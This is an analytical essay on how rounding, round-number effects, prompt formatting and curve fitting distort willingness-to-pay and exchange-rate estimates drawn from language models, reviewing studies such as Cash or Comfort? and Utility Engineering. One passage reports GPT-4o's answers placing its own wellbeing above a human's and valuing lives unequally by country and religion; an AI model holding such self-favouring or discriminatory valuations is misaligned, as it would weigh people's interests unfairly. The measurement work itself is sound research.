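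If the heaps come from the training text, they should fall on the same figures in all fourteen models. If they come from how numbers are split into tokens, the models with single-digit tokens should resemble one another and differ from those with grouped tokens. Calculating full distributions would also show how much greedy decoding adds to the heaping, since the researcher could check whether each model's greedy answer is its most likely figure.

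Tokenizers also affect how models perform on other tasks. When Altıntaş and colleagues added typing errors, unusual formatting and other changes to simple questions, average accuracy fell by 17% with the best tokenizer and 27% with the worst. Model size mattered less. Three models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

The fourteen models' tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size and method, so a difference between only two models would be weak evidence about the effect of digit treatment. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, but that amounts to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models only on multiple-choice questions, and models this small may be poor at estimating what avoiding a delay is worth. They could still show a tendency to write round prices, but the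 results might not apply to chat assistants, given how much tuning changed the random numbers.

For chat assistants, a researcher could change the answer format instead. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a proposal by Schwartz and others to write the number of digits before each number, so that $100 would start with a 3 and $1000 with a 4. A model would then have to choose the order of magnitude first. If its answers then differed by a factor of ten less often, the stopping step had probably caused some of those differences.

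Asking for the amount in words would avoid digits. If a model at temperature zero answers $200 in digits but "one hundred dollars" in words, it may have a distribution like the one in the invented example. Words would be less useful for testing whether digits cause rounding, because "one hundred" is shorter than "ninety-seven" and could also encourage a round answer.

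## Yes-or-no offers and the breaks at €10, €100 and €1,000

With a yes-or-no offer, the researcher writes the amount and the model replies with one word. This avoids several problems that arise when a model writes its own figure in answer to an open-ended question, where favourite numbers, the choice of each digit, and the decision to stop or add another zero can distort the result. But the model still has to read the amount, and some models react to particular amounts in ways that have little to do with their size.

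### Paying a user to wait, walk or hurt

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make decisions for a user. In one scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting. The prompt states the reward and the length of the wait, and allows only "Yes" or "No". The other scenarios involve walking to a different location, waiting hungry for a food delivery, and accepting a painful but harmless electric shock. Rewards ranged from €0.10 to €1,000, and each model received every offer five times at temperature 1.

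For one level of each discomfort, Cedro and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's answers to find the threshold price, the reward at which the model accepts half the time. Since the user receives the money, the threshold is the least the model would accept on the user's behalf, not the most it would pay.

| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
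|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Claude's price for an hour of waiting is about 55 times Gemini's. Newer models have replaced all six, so the thresholds are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current assistants.

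Few of these figures look round, but a threshold can still be stuck at a round amount. Llama's €0.96 stayed the same whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and Llama also accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours. If a model refuses every offer below €1 and accepts every offer of €1 or more, the fitted threshold will fall slightly below €1, between the last refused offer and the first accepted one. Llama may therefore have priced a wide range of waits at the same €1.

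The prompt's wording could contribute to this. It gives every reward in euros and cents, so 93 cents appears as "0 euros and 93 cents". A model that turned down any offer with "0 euros" would have the same threshold for every wait. But Llama can't have followed only that rule, since its thresholds for the walk and the late food were well above €1.

### Refusals at powers of ten

Cedro and colleagues also plotted how often each model accepted each combination of reward and discomfort. Most plots have a clear boundary between refusals below and acceptances above. But some models broke this pattern by refusing rewards of €10, €100 and €1,000. These refusals form horizontal lines across the plots, most clearly for DeepSeek V3 on waiting for an appointment and Llama 3.3 on waiting for food.

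A threshold price can't explain this pattern, because a model that accepts a little less than €10 for a wait should also accept €10. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, even with only five answers per offer. A model with a 90% chance of accepting any amount near €10 would have less than a 1% chance of refusing €10 in at least three of five answers, and a line in the plot means the refusals recurred across different waits.

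Heaping makes round figures too common in written answers, but here the models rejected round offers, which we would not expect from a preference for writing round numbers.

The fitted curve hides these breaks. With rewards on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve has the form

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log y))

where y is the reward, and the software picks a and b to match the answers as closely as possible. The threshold is the reward at which a + b log y equals zero. If b is positive, the curve rises all the way, so it can't dip at €10 and recover. Cedro and colleagues state this assumption of steadily rising acceptance when they define their thresholds.

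Suppose a model refuses every reward below €5 and accepts every reward above it except €10, €100 and €1,000. A researcher offers it 101 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Only three amounts break the pattern, but the best-fitting curve has a threshold of about €6.60, roughly a third too high. The curve also gives a 65% chance of acceptance at €10 and 98% at €100, though the model always refuses both.

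Error margins wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Cedro and colleagues calculated theirs by refitting the curve to 2,000 random resamples of the answers, which measures how much the threshold varies between samples but not whether the curve has the right shape. Their plots of the raw answers revealed the breaks.

### Which amounts did the models see?

The breaks could appear at exactly €10 and €100 only if the models received those offers. For the threshold fits, Cedro and colleagues describe a logarithmic scale from €0.10 to €1,000 "in 100 steps". This could mean 100 amounts, or 101 amounts with 100 steps between them, and the difference matters:

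| Grid | Offers nearest €10 | Offers nearest €100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 amounts | €9.55 and €10.48 | €97.70 and €107.23 |
| 101 amounts | €9.12, €10.00 and €10.96 | €91.20, €100.00 and €109.65 |

A grid of 100 amounts would include €1,000 but miss €1, €10 and €100. So the plots must have used either the 101-amount grid or a different set of offers, which the paper doesn't specify. Cedro and colleagues say their code is public, so it should settle the question.

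If the experiment used 101 amounts, it has another limitation. The offer template is "{euros} euros and {cents} cents", which turns €10 into "10 euros and 0 cents". The only amounts in that grid with zero cents are €1, €10, €100 and €1,000, plus €302 if the software rounds €301.995 to the nearest cent, so there would be no offers of €20 or €37 for comparison. The models might then be reacting to powers of ten, to whole amounts in general, or to the odd phrase "0 cents".

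### Possible causes

Cedro and colleagues don't identify a cause, so any explanation is conjecture. The phrase "0 cents" is a plausible cause, because models also reacted oddly to zeros elsewhere in an offer. Every model, in at least one scenario, tended to reject or undervalue a reward that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. Cedro and colleagues compare this to people turning down free money. If a model treats a zero in an offer as a sign that something is wrong, that could explain both kinds of refusal.

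The round amount itself might instead seem suspicious. A flat €1,000 for a short wait could look more like a scam than €912.01 does. This explanation is less convincing for €10, which is a believable discount.

Tokenization doesn't seem to explain Llama's refusals, because newer Llama models encode 12 and 109 as single tokens, just as they do 10 and 100.

Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the breaks for DeepSeek and Mixtral, and it also reduced refusals of free rewards. This fits the idea that the models react to the wording and that reasoning corrects the reaction, but the breaks could also come from a suspicion of round amounts that reasoning reduces. Cedro and colleagues made this comparison only for appointments, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would remove Llama's breaks on food deliveries.

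A few extra offers could separate the explanations. Suppose a model would normally accept €10 or more for a certain wait:

| Offer | If "0 cents" causes the refusal | If a power of ten causes it |
|---|---|---|
| "10 euros and 0 cents" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "37 euros and 0 cents" | Refuse | Accept |
| "10 euros" | Accept | Refuse |

### Willingness to pay as a ratio

The hotel-room study infers willingness to pay from choices between two rooms instead. Reusens and colleagues, whose team at the University of Antwerp overlaps with that of *Cash or Comfort?*, assumed that each room has a utility, or overall attractiveness, made up of a contribution from each feature:

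U = β_view × view + β_club × club + … + β_price × price

The probability of choosing room A is then e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B)). The coefficients, written β, say how strongly each feature affects the choice. A harbour view adds β_view to the utility, and a higher price reduces it, because β_price is negative. Willingness to pay for the view is the price increase that would exactly cancel its benefit:

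willingness to pay = −β_view / β_price

Reusens and colleagues first divided each feature by its standard deviation, so the ratio of the view coefficient to the price coefficient has to be converted back to dollars. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients were 3.09 for the view and −13.25 for the price. The standard deviations were about HK$566 for the price and 0.5 for the view (counted as 0 or 1). The value of a harbour view is therefore (3.09 / 13.25) × (566 / 0.5), or about HK$264 a night.

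Gemini saw only prices of HK$1,600, 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200, and never read or wrote the figure 264. An estimate like this can take almost any value, so it doesn't heap the way written answers do, but its exact-looking digits don't show how precise it is. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms, Gemini's value for the view changed only to HK$241, but GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Shortening the description of the hotel club cut Llama 3.3's value for club access from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

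The ratio is especially unstable when price has little effect on a model's choices. In one version, the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company would pay for everything. Gemini's value for club access was then HK$92,562 a night, nearly 29 times the price of the most expensive room, presumably because the ratio divides by a price coefficient that was close to zero. When the prompt also included three past choices of the more expensive room, the price coefficient became positive, meaning that a higher price made Gemini more likely to choose a room, and the ratio no longer made sense as a valuation.

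This experiment couldn't have detected breaks like those at €10 and €100. All five prices are multiples of 400, none was paired with a nearby price that was less round, and the formula gives every extra dollar the same effect. Reusens and colleagues describe their results as average values rather than the exact prices at which a model would switch.

They ran one experiment that incidentally tests for an effect of round prices. They converted the prices to US dollars at a rate of 0.13, which would make them $208, $260, $312, $364 and $416. The results were mostly similar, though GPT-4o's value for club access became more extreme. Round prices therefore probably don't explain the general pattern of the estimates, but the evidence is indirect because the currency also changed.

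### How formatting changes the value of an hour

Changing how a question looks can also change the answer. Cedro and colleagues found a case where a single space made Gemini 2.0 Flash reject an offer it had accepted, even at temperature zero. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, measured how much such changes affect willingness to pay. The paper's current version tests four newer open models on choices between two flights, each costing $200 or $350 and taking two or five hours, which gives 16 possible questions.

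Mohammadi read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from each model, so random sampling could not affect the results. The logarithm of their ratio served as a score, and a regression estimated how that score depends on the differences in price and travel time. Dividing the time coefficient by the price coefficient gave a value in dollars per hour saved. Mohammadi repeated this for all 64 combinations of six formatting changes, such as adding a blank line, replacing commas with semicolons, or putting "A or B" in brackets.

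| Model | Value of an hour, original format | Range over 64 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $52.33–59.85 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $54.88–85.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $48.50–54.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.97–55.19 |

Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, could appear to value an hour at either $55 or $86, even with the same words, prices and times. Wording can also change how strongly a model responds to price. On one question, raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's score for that flight by 3.25 in the original version, but by only 2.50 after Mohammadi made ten changes to formatting and wording.

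Formatting had less effect on the other three models, but their estimates have a different problem. They are all close to $50, which is also the price of an hour built into the experiment, since the faster flight costs $150 more and saves three hours. Mohammadi points out that the formula does not force the estimate towards this figure. The same thing happens with the other two products in the study, however:

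| Product | Difference between the options | Built-in rate | Estimates from the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | $150 for 3 hours | $50 per hour | $50.83–60.85 |
| Hotels | $90 for 6 miles | $15 per mile | $12.05–16.86 |
| Smartphones | $300 for 384 GB | $0.78 per GB | $0.68–0.98 |

All twelve estimates are within about 25% of the built-in rate. Mohammadi may have chosen realistic amounts that happen to be similar to the models' values. Or the models may give "cheaper" and "faster" about the same weight, regardless of how much cheaper or faster a flight is. Such a model would seem to value an hour at $50 in this experiment, but at $20 if the flights cost $200 and $260. Repeating the experiment with different price gaps would show which explanation is right.

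Mohammadi also told the models that they were a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying. The value of an hour fell to $25.33 for the larger Gemma model and $24.83 for the smaller one. A model that never pays for time would produce almost the same figures, even though they look like moderate valuations of time.

Suppose a model always picks the cheaper flight and uses travel time only to break ties, and suppose its score is equally strong whenever the flights differ in price or time. Price differs in 8 of the 16 questions and decides all 8. Time also differs in 8, but it decides only the 4 where prices are equal. In the other 4, the model picks the faster flight twice and the slower one twice, so the effect of time cancels out. Time therefore has half the effect of price overall, and the regression gives half the built-in rate, or $25 an hour, even though the model would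 never choose a flight that costs a dollar more to save three hours.

The smaller Gemma model chose almost like this. Given the same description of the consumer, it put a probability of over 99.9999% on a five-hour flight for $200 instead of a two-hour flight for $350. That choice fits the price-first rule, but it also fits a real value of time well below $50 an hour. Replacing the $350 flight with a two-hour flight for $201 would distinguish the two explanations, because a model with any substantial value of time should choose it despite the extra dollar.

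## What rounded answers do to implied exchange rates

Rounding either of two dollar answers distorts the exchange rate calculated from them. A search found no published exchange rates calculated from models' stated dollar answers, so the answers below are invented examples unless they come from a named study.

### The range behind a stated rate

Suppose a model's value for good A lies between a₁ and a₂, and its value for good B lies between b₁ and b₂. The rate A/B is lowest when A is as small and B as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

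a₁ / b₂ ≤ A / B ≤ a₂ / b₁

The width of this range depends on how the model rounds. Suppose it gives the nearest prominent number, judging nearness by ratio rather than in dollars. The boundary between two neighbouring prominent numbers is then the square root of their product, which is $7.07 for $5 and $10 and $14.14 for $10 and $20. An answer of $10 therefore covers $7.07 to $14.14, and an answer of $50 covers $31.62 to $70.71. If the model answers $50 for one good and $10 for another, the stated rate is 5, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2.24 (31.62 / 14.14) to 10 (70.71 / 7.07). Judging nearness in dollars would give a similar range, 2.33 to 10.

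For the $50 flight delay and the $100 lost suitcase from the first section, the stated rate is 2, but the true rate could be anything from 1 to 4.47.

The true rate is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because one value would have to be near the top of its interval and the other near the bottom. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval on a logarithmic scale, half of the pairs stated as $50 and $10 have a true rate between 3.8 and 5.9, and nine in ten have one between 2.8 and 7.9.

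Rounding to the nearest $10 has a different effect. All the pairs below have a stated rate of 5:

| Stated answers | True rate, nearest $10 | True rate, nearest prominent number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 and $10 | 3.0–11.0 | 2.24–10 |
| $100 and $20 | 3.8–7.0 | 2.24–10 |
| $500 and $100 | 4.7–5.3 | 2.24–10 |
| $5,000 and $1,000 | 4.97–5.03 | 2.24–10 |

When answers are rounded to the nearest $10, most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller figure. An answer of $20 covers $15 to $25, so the top of its interval is 67% above the bottom, while for $100 the difference is only 11%. A researcher can therefore get a more precise rate by asking about more expensive goods, or about larger quantities of cheap ones. That doesn't work when answers are rounded to prominent numbers, because their intervals grow in proportion to the amounts, so the highest possible rate is always between four and five times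 the lowest.

An answer of $100 fits both rounding rules, but other answers can help the researcher tell which one the model follows. When Alexander and Kling asked for the maximum tax a household should pay for cleaner water, GPT-4o mini's median answers ranged from $400 to $1,200 a year. Neither is a prominent number, so the model probably rounded more finely. If it rounded to the nearest $100, the highest unrounded value would be between 2.6 and 3.6 times the lowest.

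If reasoning raised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's tax amounts by the same factor of 2.8, the factor would cancel out and the exchange rates between scenarios would stay the same. Rounding can change these rates because it raises some answers and lowers others.

### False equality, false gaps and a short menu of rates

Rounding can make different values look equal. If a model values one good at $80 and another at $130 but rounds both answers to $100, the implied exchange rate is 1, even though the model values the second good over 60% more than the first.

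Rounding can create a gap between values that are almost the same. The boundary between $100 and $200 is $141.42, so a value of $140 becomes $100 and a value of $142 becomes $200. The stated exchange rate is then 2, although the true rate is 1.01. The largest false gap is between $20 and $50, where values of $31 and $32 produce a stated rate of 2.5.

If a model rounds every answer by the same rule, the rounding can make two different values look equal, but it can't reverse their order. The order can reverse if the model rounds only some answers. For example, a model that values two goods at $140 and $120 might round the first to $100 and state the second exactly, which makes the less valuable good look more valuable.

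Prominent numbers also allow very few rates. They all begin with 1, 2 or 5, so dividing one by another always gives a figure that begins with 1, 2, 2.5, 4 or 5. No pair of answers can produce a rate of 3 or 7. A true rate of 3 has to appear as something else, and the result depends on how expensive the goods are:

| True values | Stated answers | True rate | Stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 and $10 | $20 and $10 | 3 | 2 |
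| $36 and $12 | $50 and $10 | 3 | 5 |
| $60 and $20 | $50 and $20 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $90 and $30 | $100 and $20 | 3 | 5 |
| $120 and $40 | $100 and $50 | 3 | 2 |
| $180 and $60 | $200 and $50 | 3 | 4 |

This can mislead anyone comparing models. If one model has the values in the first row and another has those in the second, both value the goods in exactly the same ratio. Yet the stated rates suggest that the second model gives the more valuable good two and a half times as much relative weight.

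Even a change of currency can alter the implied exchange rate between two goods. For example, a model that values the goods at US$120 and US$40 might round these to $100 and $50 when asked in US dollars, a rate of 2. At the conversion rate Reusens and colleagues used for hotel prices, the same values are about HK$923 and HK$308, which the model might round to HK$1,000 and HK$200 when asked in Hong Kong dollars, a rate of 5.

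### Rounding a published set of values

Alexander and Kling's study also contains dollar values that can show how much detail rounding would remove. The models voted yes or no on nine cleanup scenarios at ten tax levels, and a curve fitted to the votes gave a dollar value for each scenario. The scenarios combined three improvements in water quality with three areas: the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, and a region about 25 times larger that includes the household's own watershed. Level 1 on the study's water quality scale is the natural state, so raising all water to at least Level 2 is a bigger improvement than raising it to at least Level 3.

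These are the values for Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, when it advised a household with an income of $75,000. The second figure in each cell is the nearest prominent number.

| Area | One level better everywhere | At least Level 2 | At least Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | $1,155 → $1,000 | $1,808 → $2,000 | $1,220 → $1,000 |
| Other watershed | $462 → $500 | $651 → $500 | $485 → $500 |
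| Whole region | $1,463 → $2,000 | $1,753 → $2,000 | $1,058 → $1,000 |

Rounding leaves only three different figures among the nine values. In the other watershed, all three improvements round to the same figure, although the fitted value for Level 2 is 41% higher than for the one-level improvement. The one-level improvement is worth 27% more for the whole region than for the household's own watershed before rounding, and twice as much after rounding.

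In the fitted values, improving the household's own watershed by one level is worth 2.5 times as much as improving the other watershed by one level. The 95% range for this rate, based on the published standard errors, is about 1.9 to 3.3. If the model's answers had instead been $1,000 and $500, the rate would be 2, and rounding alone would allow anything from 1 to 4.47. Rounding would then create more uncertainty than the sampling error in 100 votes per scenario.

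Rounding could also hide a failed check. Alexander and Kling apply scope tests, which check whether a larger good is worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. The whole region contains the household's own watershed, but Sonnet 5's fitted value for reaching Level 3 is lower for the region ($1,058) than for the watershed ($1,220). The difference is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If the answers were rounded, both values would be $1,000, the model would pass, and a researcher would have no reason to investigate.

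In the same study, people valued a one-level improvement at an average of $316 for their own watershed and $165 for another, a rate of 1.9. On a log scale, the midpoint between $200 and $500 is $316.23, so both values round to $200 and the rate becomes 1. If the first value were $317, it would round to $500 and the rate would be 2.5. The $316 estimate has a standard error of $13, which is too large to tell which side of the midpoint the true average is on.

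Yes-or-no offers have a rounding interval too, but the researcher sets its width. Alexander and Kling's main scoring rule takes the first tax level at which fewer than half of the votes are "yes". A model's threshold price could be anywhere between that level and the one below it. The ten levels run from $20 to $3,000, so each is on average about 1.75 times the one before. For two values found this way, the highest possible exchange rate is typically about three times the lowest. That range is narrower than with prominent numbers, and more tax levels would narrow it further.

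### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

When a researcher varies the quantity of a good, rounding turns a steady rise into steps. Suppose avoiding a delay is worth exactly $20 an hour to a model, and it always answers with the nearest prominent number:

| Length of delay | True value | Stated answer | Stated value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20 | $20 | $20.00 |
| 2 hours | $40 | $50 | $25.00 |
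| 3 hours | $60 | $50 | $16.67 |
| 4 hours | $80 | $100 | $25.00 |
| 5 hours | $100 | $100 | $20.00 |
| 6 hours | $120 | $100 | $16.67 |
| 7 hours | $140 | $100 | $14.29 |
| 8 hours | $160 | $200 | $25.00 |

Rounding can make the same underlying values look different depending on which delays a researcher asks about. A researcher who asked only about four and seven hours would get $100 both times and might conclude that the model ignores the length of the delay. Another who asked about seven and eight hours would see the value double for one extra hour. A third who asked about one and ten hours would get $20 and $200, which is exactly right.

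An unchanged answer is stronger evidence of indifference to quantity when it covers a wider range of quantities. The highest value that rounds to a given prominent number is at most 2.24 times the lowest. If value is proportional to quantity, the answer has to change by the time the quantity has grown by that factor. If value grows with the square root of quantity, the answer can stay the same until the quantity has grown fivefold. An answer of $100 for both one hour and ten hours would therefore need an explanation other than rounding, such as habit, a limit on what the model would spend, or a value that hardly grows with quantity.

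The jumps are easier to misread when the subject is moral. If a model values rescuing animals from a fire at $20 each, seven animals are worth $140 and eight are worth $160. Rounded to the nearest hundred, its answers are $100 and $200. Someone might infer that the model considers eight animals a disaster but not seven, when the value rose by the same $20 that every additional animal adds.

Questions about a second species can distinguish the two explanations. If the model values that species at $40 an animal, rounding would move the jump to between three and four animals, where the unrounded value goes from $120 to $160. If the jump instead reflects a moral threshold based on the number of animals, it would stay between seven and eight.

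### When errors cancel

Averaging over many goods can remove much of the error, but only under certain conditions. Suppose many pairs of goods have a true rate of 3, and their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many lie between $10 and $20 as between $50 and $100. About 35% of the pairs would have a stated rate of 2, 22% a rate of 2.5, 18% a rate of 4 and 26% a rate of 5. The geometric mean of these rates, which averages their logarithms, is exactly 3. The ordinary average is 3.23, or 8% too high.

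Rounding errors cancel across goods because each good is as likely to be rounded up as down. That stops being true if the goods have similar values. Ten goods worth between $72 and $90 would all round up to $100. Adding ten more from the same range would not cancel the errors, and neither would asking about the same goods again if the model gives the same answers.

The errors also don't cancel when every rate uses the same comparison good. Suppose a study measures everything in lost suitcases, and the model rounds the value of a suitcase from $75 up to $100. Every rate is then 25% too low on average, however many goods the study covers. The ranking of the other goods would be unaffected, since they all share the error, but a claim such as "a cancelled flight is as bad as three lost suitcases" would be wrong. Using a few comparison goods with very different values would reduce this risk.

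The way a researcher averages also matters. Suppose a model values good A at $100 and good B at $50 in one conversation, and the reverse in the next. The average of A/B is (2 + 0.5) / 2, or 1.25. The average of B/A is also 1.25, so each good seems to be worth 25% more than the other. Dividing the average answer for A by the average answer for B gives 1, as does taking the geometric mean of the two ratios.

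The mean of the ratios differs from the ratio of the means because a low answer for B raises the rate by more than an equally distant high answer lowers it. If the answers for the two goods vary independently,

mean(A/B) = mean(A) × mean(1/B)

and mean(1/B) is larger than 1/mean(B) whenever B varies. Rounding can supply that variation. Suppose A is always $200, while the model values B at $70 in one conversation and $71 in another. It answers $50 the first time and $100 the second. The true rate is about 2.84, but the mean of the stated rates is (4 + 2) / 2, or 3, and the ratio of the means is 200 / 75, or 2.67.

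Both results are valid because they answer different questions. The ratio of means compares total values, so the largest dollar answers influence it most. The mean of ratios weights each conversation equally, but it depends on which good is in the denominator. The geometric mean avoids that dependence, so it is a better choice for exchange rates.

### Exchange rates from pairwise choices

*Utility Engineering* derives its exchange rates from choices between pairs of outcomes, not from stated dollar values. Each outcome is a quantity of some good, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. The prompt asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. In the paper's conference version, each comparison has 20 replies, ten for each order of the two outcomes. Swapping the order matters because some models keep choosing the same letter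 when they have no clear preference.

A statistical model then gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to match the replies as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability, using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the predicted chance of choosing each is 50%.

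The next step fits a curve for each good X, to show how utility changes with the quantity N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The slope a_X measures how much more utility comes from a larger quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. Setting the curves for goods i and j equal gives the quantity of i that matches a given quantity of j:

ln(N_i) = (a_j ln(N_j) + b_j − b_i) / a_i

If both slopes are 0.5 and b_j is 1.15 higher than b_i, one unit of j is worth e^(1.15 / 0.5), or about ten, units of i. The paper's best-known result is about this size: GPT-4o's answers implied that roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The paper also reports a rate of roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and finds that GPT-4o's answers placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It uses the geometric mean to average rates across models or goods.

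As with the hotel-room choices, the model never writes an amount, so the rate can take any value, including 3 or 7. Dividing dollar values treats two $50 delays as equal to one $100 suitcase, which is right only if the second delay matters as much as the first. *Utility Engineering* avoids this assumption by comparing different quantities directly, so it can measure how value changes as quantities grow.

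A single rate can still oversimplify the result, because the rate is the same at every quantity only if the two slopes are equal. If the slope for good i in the example above were 0.4 instead of 0.5, one unit of j would match about 18 units of i, but 100 units of j would match about 5,600, or 56 per unit of j.

The rate is also very sensitive to small errors in the curves. *Utility Engineering* leaves out goods whose mean squared error is above 0.05, on a utility scale from about −3 to 3. A good just inside that limit has a typical error of about 0.22 at each quantity. An error of that size corresponds to a 56% difference in quantity if the slope is 0.5, and to a factor of about 2.4 if the slope is 0.25. Fitting one curve through many quantities averages out some of this error, but not errors that go in the same direction at every quantity.

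The paper tests whether the utilities stay stable when the language, punctuation or wording of the question changes, and finds high correlations. These correlations are stronger evidence that the ranking of outcomes is stable than that the exchange rates are. If new wording raised the utility of every outcome involving American lives by 0.3, the correlation across a large set of outcomes might hardly change, but with a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate would change by a factor of 1.8.

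People can also reintroduce rounding when they report results. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium describes GPT-4o as valuing Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones in the earlier study. Dividing that by the rate of roughly 10 for Japanese lives suggests that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life as much as two Japanese lives. But if "roughly 20" and "roughly 10" are the nearest prominent numbers, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 4.47. Calculating the rate between two countries directly from the fitted curves avoids this rounding.

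Round figures can still appear in the options that the model reads. The paper's example outcomes include receiving $10, $5,000 and $500,000, and a separate experiment on patience compares $1,000 now with between $500 and $30,000 later. For the exchange rates, the method description gives the quantities only as N₁, N₂ and so on. If they were all round, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, the experiment could not detect an unusual reaction to round numbers like the refusals of €10 and €100. A smooth curve could also hide such a reaction, as it did for the yes-or-no offers. Including 97 and 103 lives alongside 100 would test for this but require more questions. The main set of 500 outcomes already required 8,965 comparisons, or about 179,000 replies from each model at 20 replies per comparison, whereas dividing two stated dollar values requires only two replies.

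## Ways to recover a value from a rounded answer

A researcher can recover some of the precision lost to rounding by collecting more answers, analysing them differently or changing the question. Each method works only under certain conditions, and none helps much if the model gives the same figure whatever the good is worth.

### Asking again

Suppose a model answers $100 in 70% of conversations and $200 in the other 30%. The mean is $130 and the geometric mean is about $123, although the model never gave either figure. Asking repeatedly helps because the model's value varies between conversations. If the model rounds to the nearest prominent number, its value is below the boundary of $141 in 70% of conversations and above it in the other 30%.

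The average can still differ from the median of the underlying value. With a 70/30 split, that median is close to $140 if the value varies by only 1% or 2%, and about $127 if it varies by about 20%.

The average also depends on the temperature setting. If the model chooses between the two figures in a single step at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the share of $100 answers to 84% and reduce the mean to about $116. At temperature 0, every answer would be $100, so averaging many answers would leave the same rounding interval as a single answer, from $71 to $141.

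Calculating the whole answer distribution, as Ansari did for random numbers, removes the sampling error and can reveal small probabilities on figures such as $120 that might not appear in a hundred conversations. It doesn't remove the heaps, because they are part of the distribution.

Changing the quantity of the good is often more informative than repeating the question. If a model's answer jumps from $100 to $200 between seven and eight hours of delay, the value crosses $141 somewhere between those lengths. If every hour is worth the same, an hour is worth between $17.68 and $20.20.

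Finding an exchange rate doesn't require knowing the boundary. Suppose the same jump occurs at 3.5 km for walking with heavy luggage and at seven hours for a delay. If the model rounds both values by the same rule, 3.5 km of walking is about as bad as seven hours of delay. This method takes more questions, and it fails if the answer stays at $100 for every quantity.

### Treating an answer as an interval

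If someone ticks $200 on a payment scale where the next amount is $500, the most they would pay is at least $200 but less than $500. *OLS versus ML estimation of non-market resource values* (Cameron and Huppert, 1989) compares two ways to analyse such answers. The simpler one replaces each interval with its midpoint, here $350, and runs an ordinary regression. The other, maximum likelihood, keeps the intervals and finds the distribution of values that makes the observed ticks most likely.

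If the logarithms of people's values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a tick that covers the interval from L to U is

P(L ≤ value < U) = Φ((ln U − μ) / σ) − Φ((ln L − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software multiplies these probabilities across all respondents and finds the μ and σ that give the largest product.

Cameron and Huppert found that the midpoint method can bias both the estimated value of the good and the estimated effects of other variables, depending on the design of the card. One reason is that people's values are rarely spread evenly within an interval. If the median value is $60 and σ is 1, the people who tick $200 have an average value of about $293, so a midpoint of $350 is almost 20% too high.

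A model answering an open-ended question has no printed list, so the researcher has to assume the intervals. Suppose that 100 answers consist of ten at $50, sixty at $100 and thirty at $200. The estimated median depends heavily on the assumed rounding rule:

| Assumed rule | Values behind an answer of $100 | Estimated median |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prominent number, by ratio | $71–141 | $116 |
| Nearest prominent number, in dollars | $75–150 | $123 |
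| Next prominent number down | $100–200 | $164 |

The choice of rule matters less for exchange rates, which divide the estimate for one good by the estimate for another. Changing from the first rule to the last raises each boundary by either 41% or 58%, so both estimates rise by similar proportions and most of the change cancels out. But if all 100 answers are $100, the method can't narrow down the value within the interval, whichever rule is correct.

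### Inferring a respondent's rounding habit

A respondent's other answers can help set the intervals. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, did this with the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that asks for the percentage chance of future events. Someone who answers every question with 0, 50 or 100 probably rounds coarsely, so an answer of 50 might mean anything from 25 to 75. If the same person had answered 30 and 70 elsewhere, 50 would more plausibly mean something from 45 to 55.

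In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) extended the method to seven waves of the survey between 2002 and 2014. They infer how coarsely each person rounds, separately for health, personal finances and the general economy, then replace each answer with an interval. They also treat the middle of the scale separately from its ends, because about half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite.

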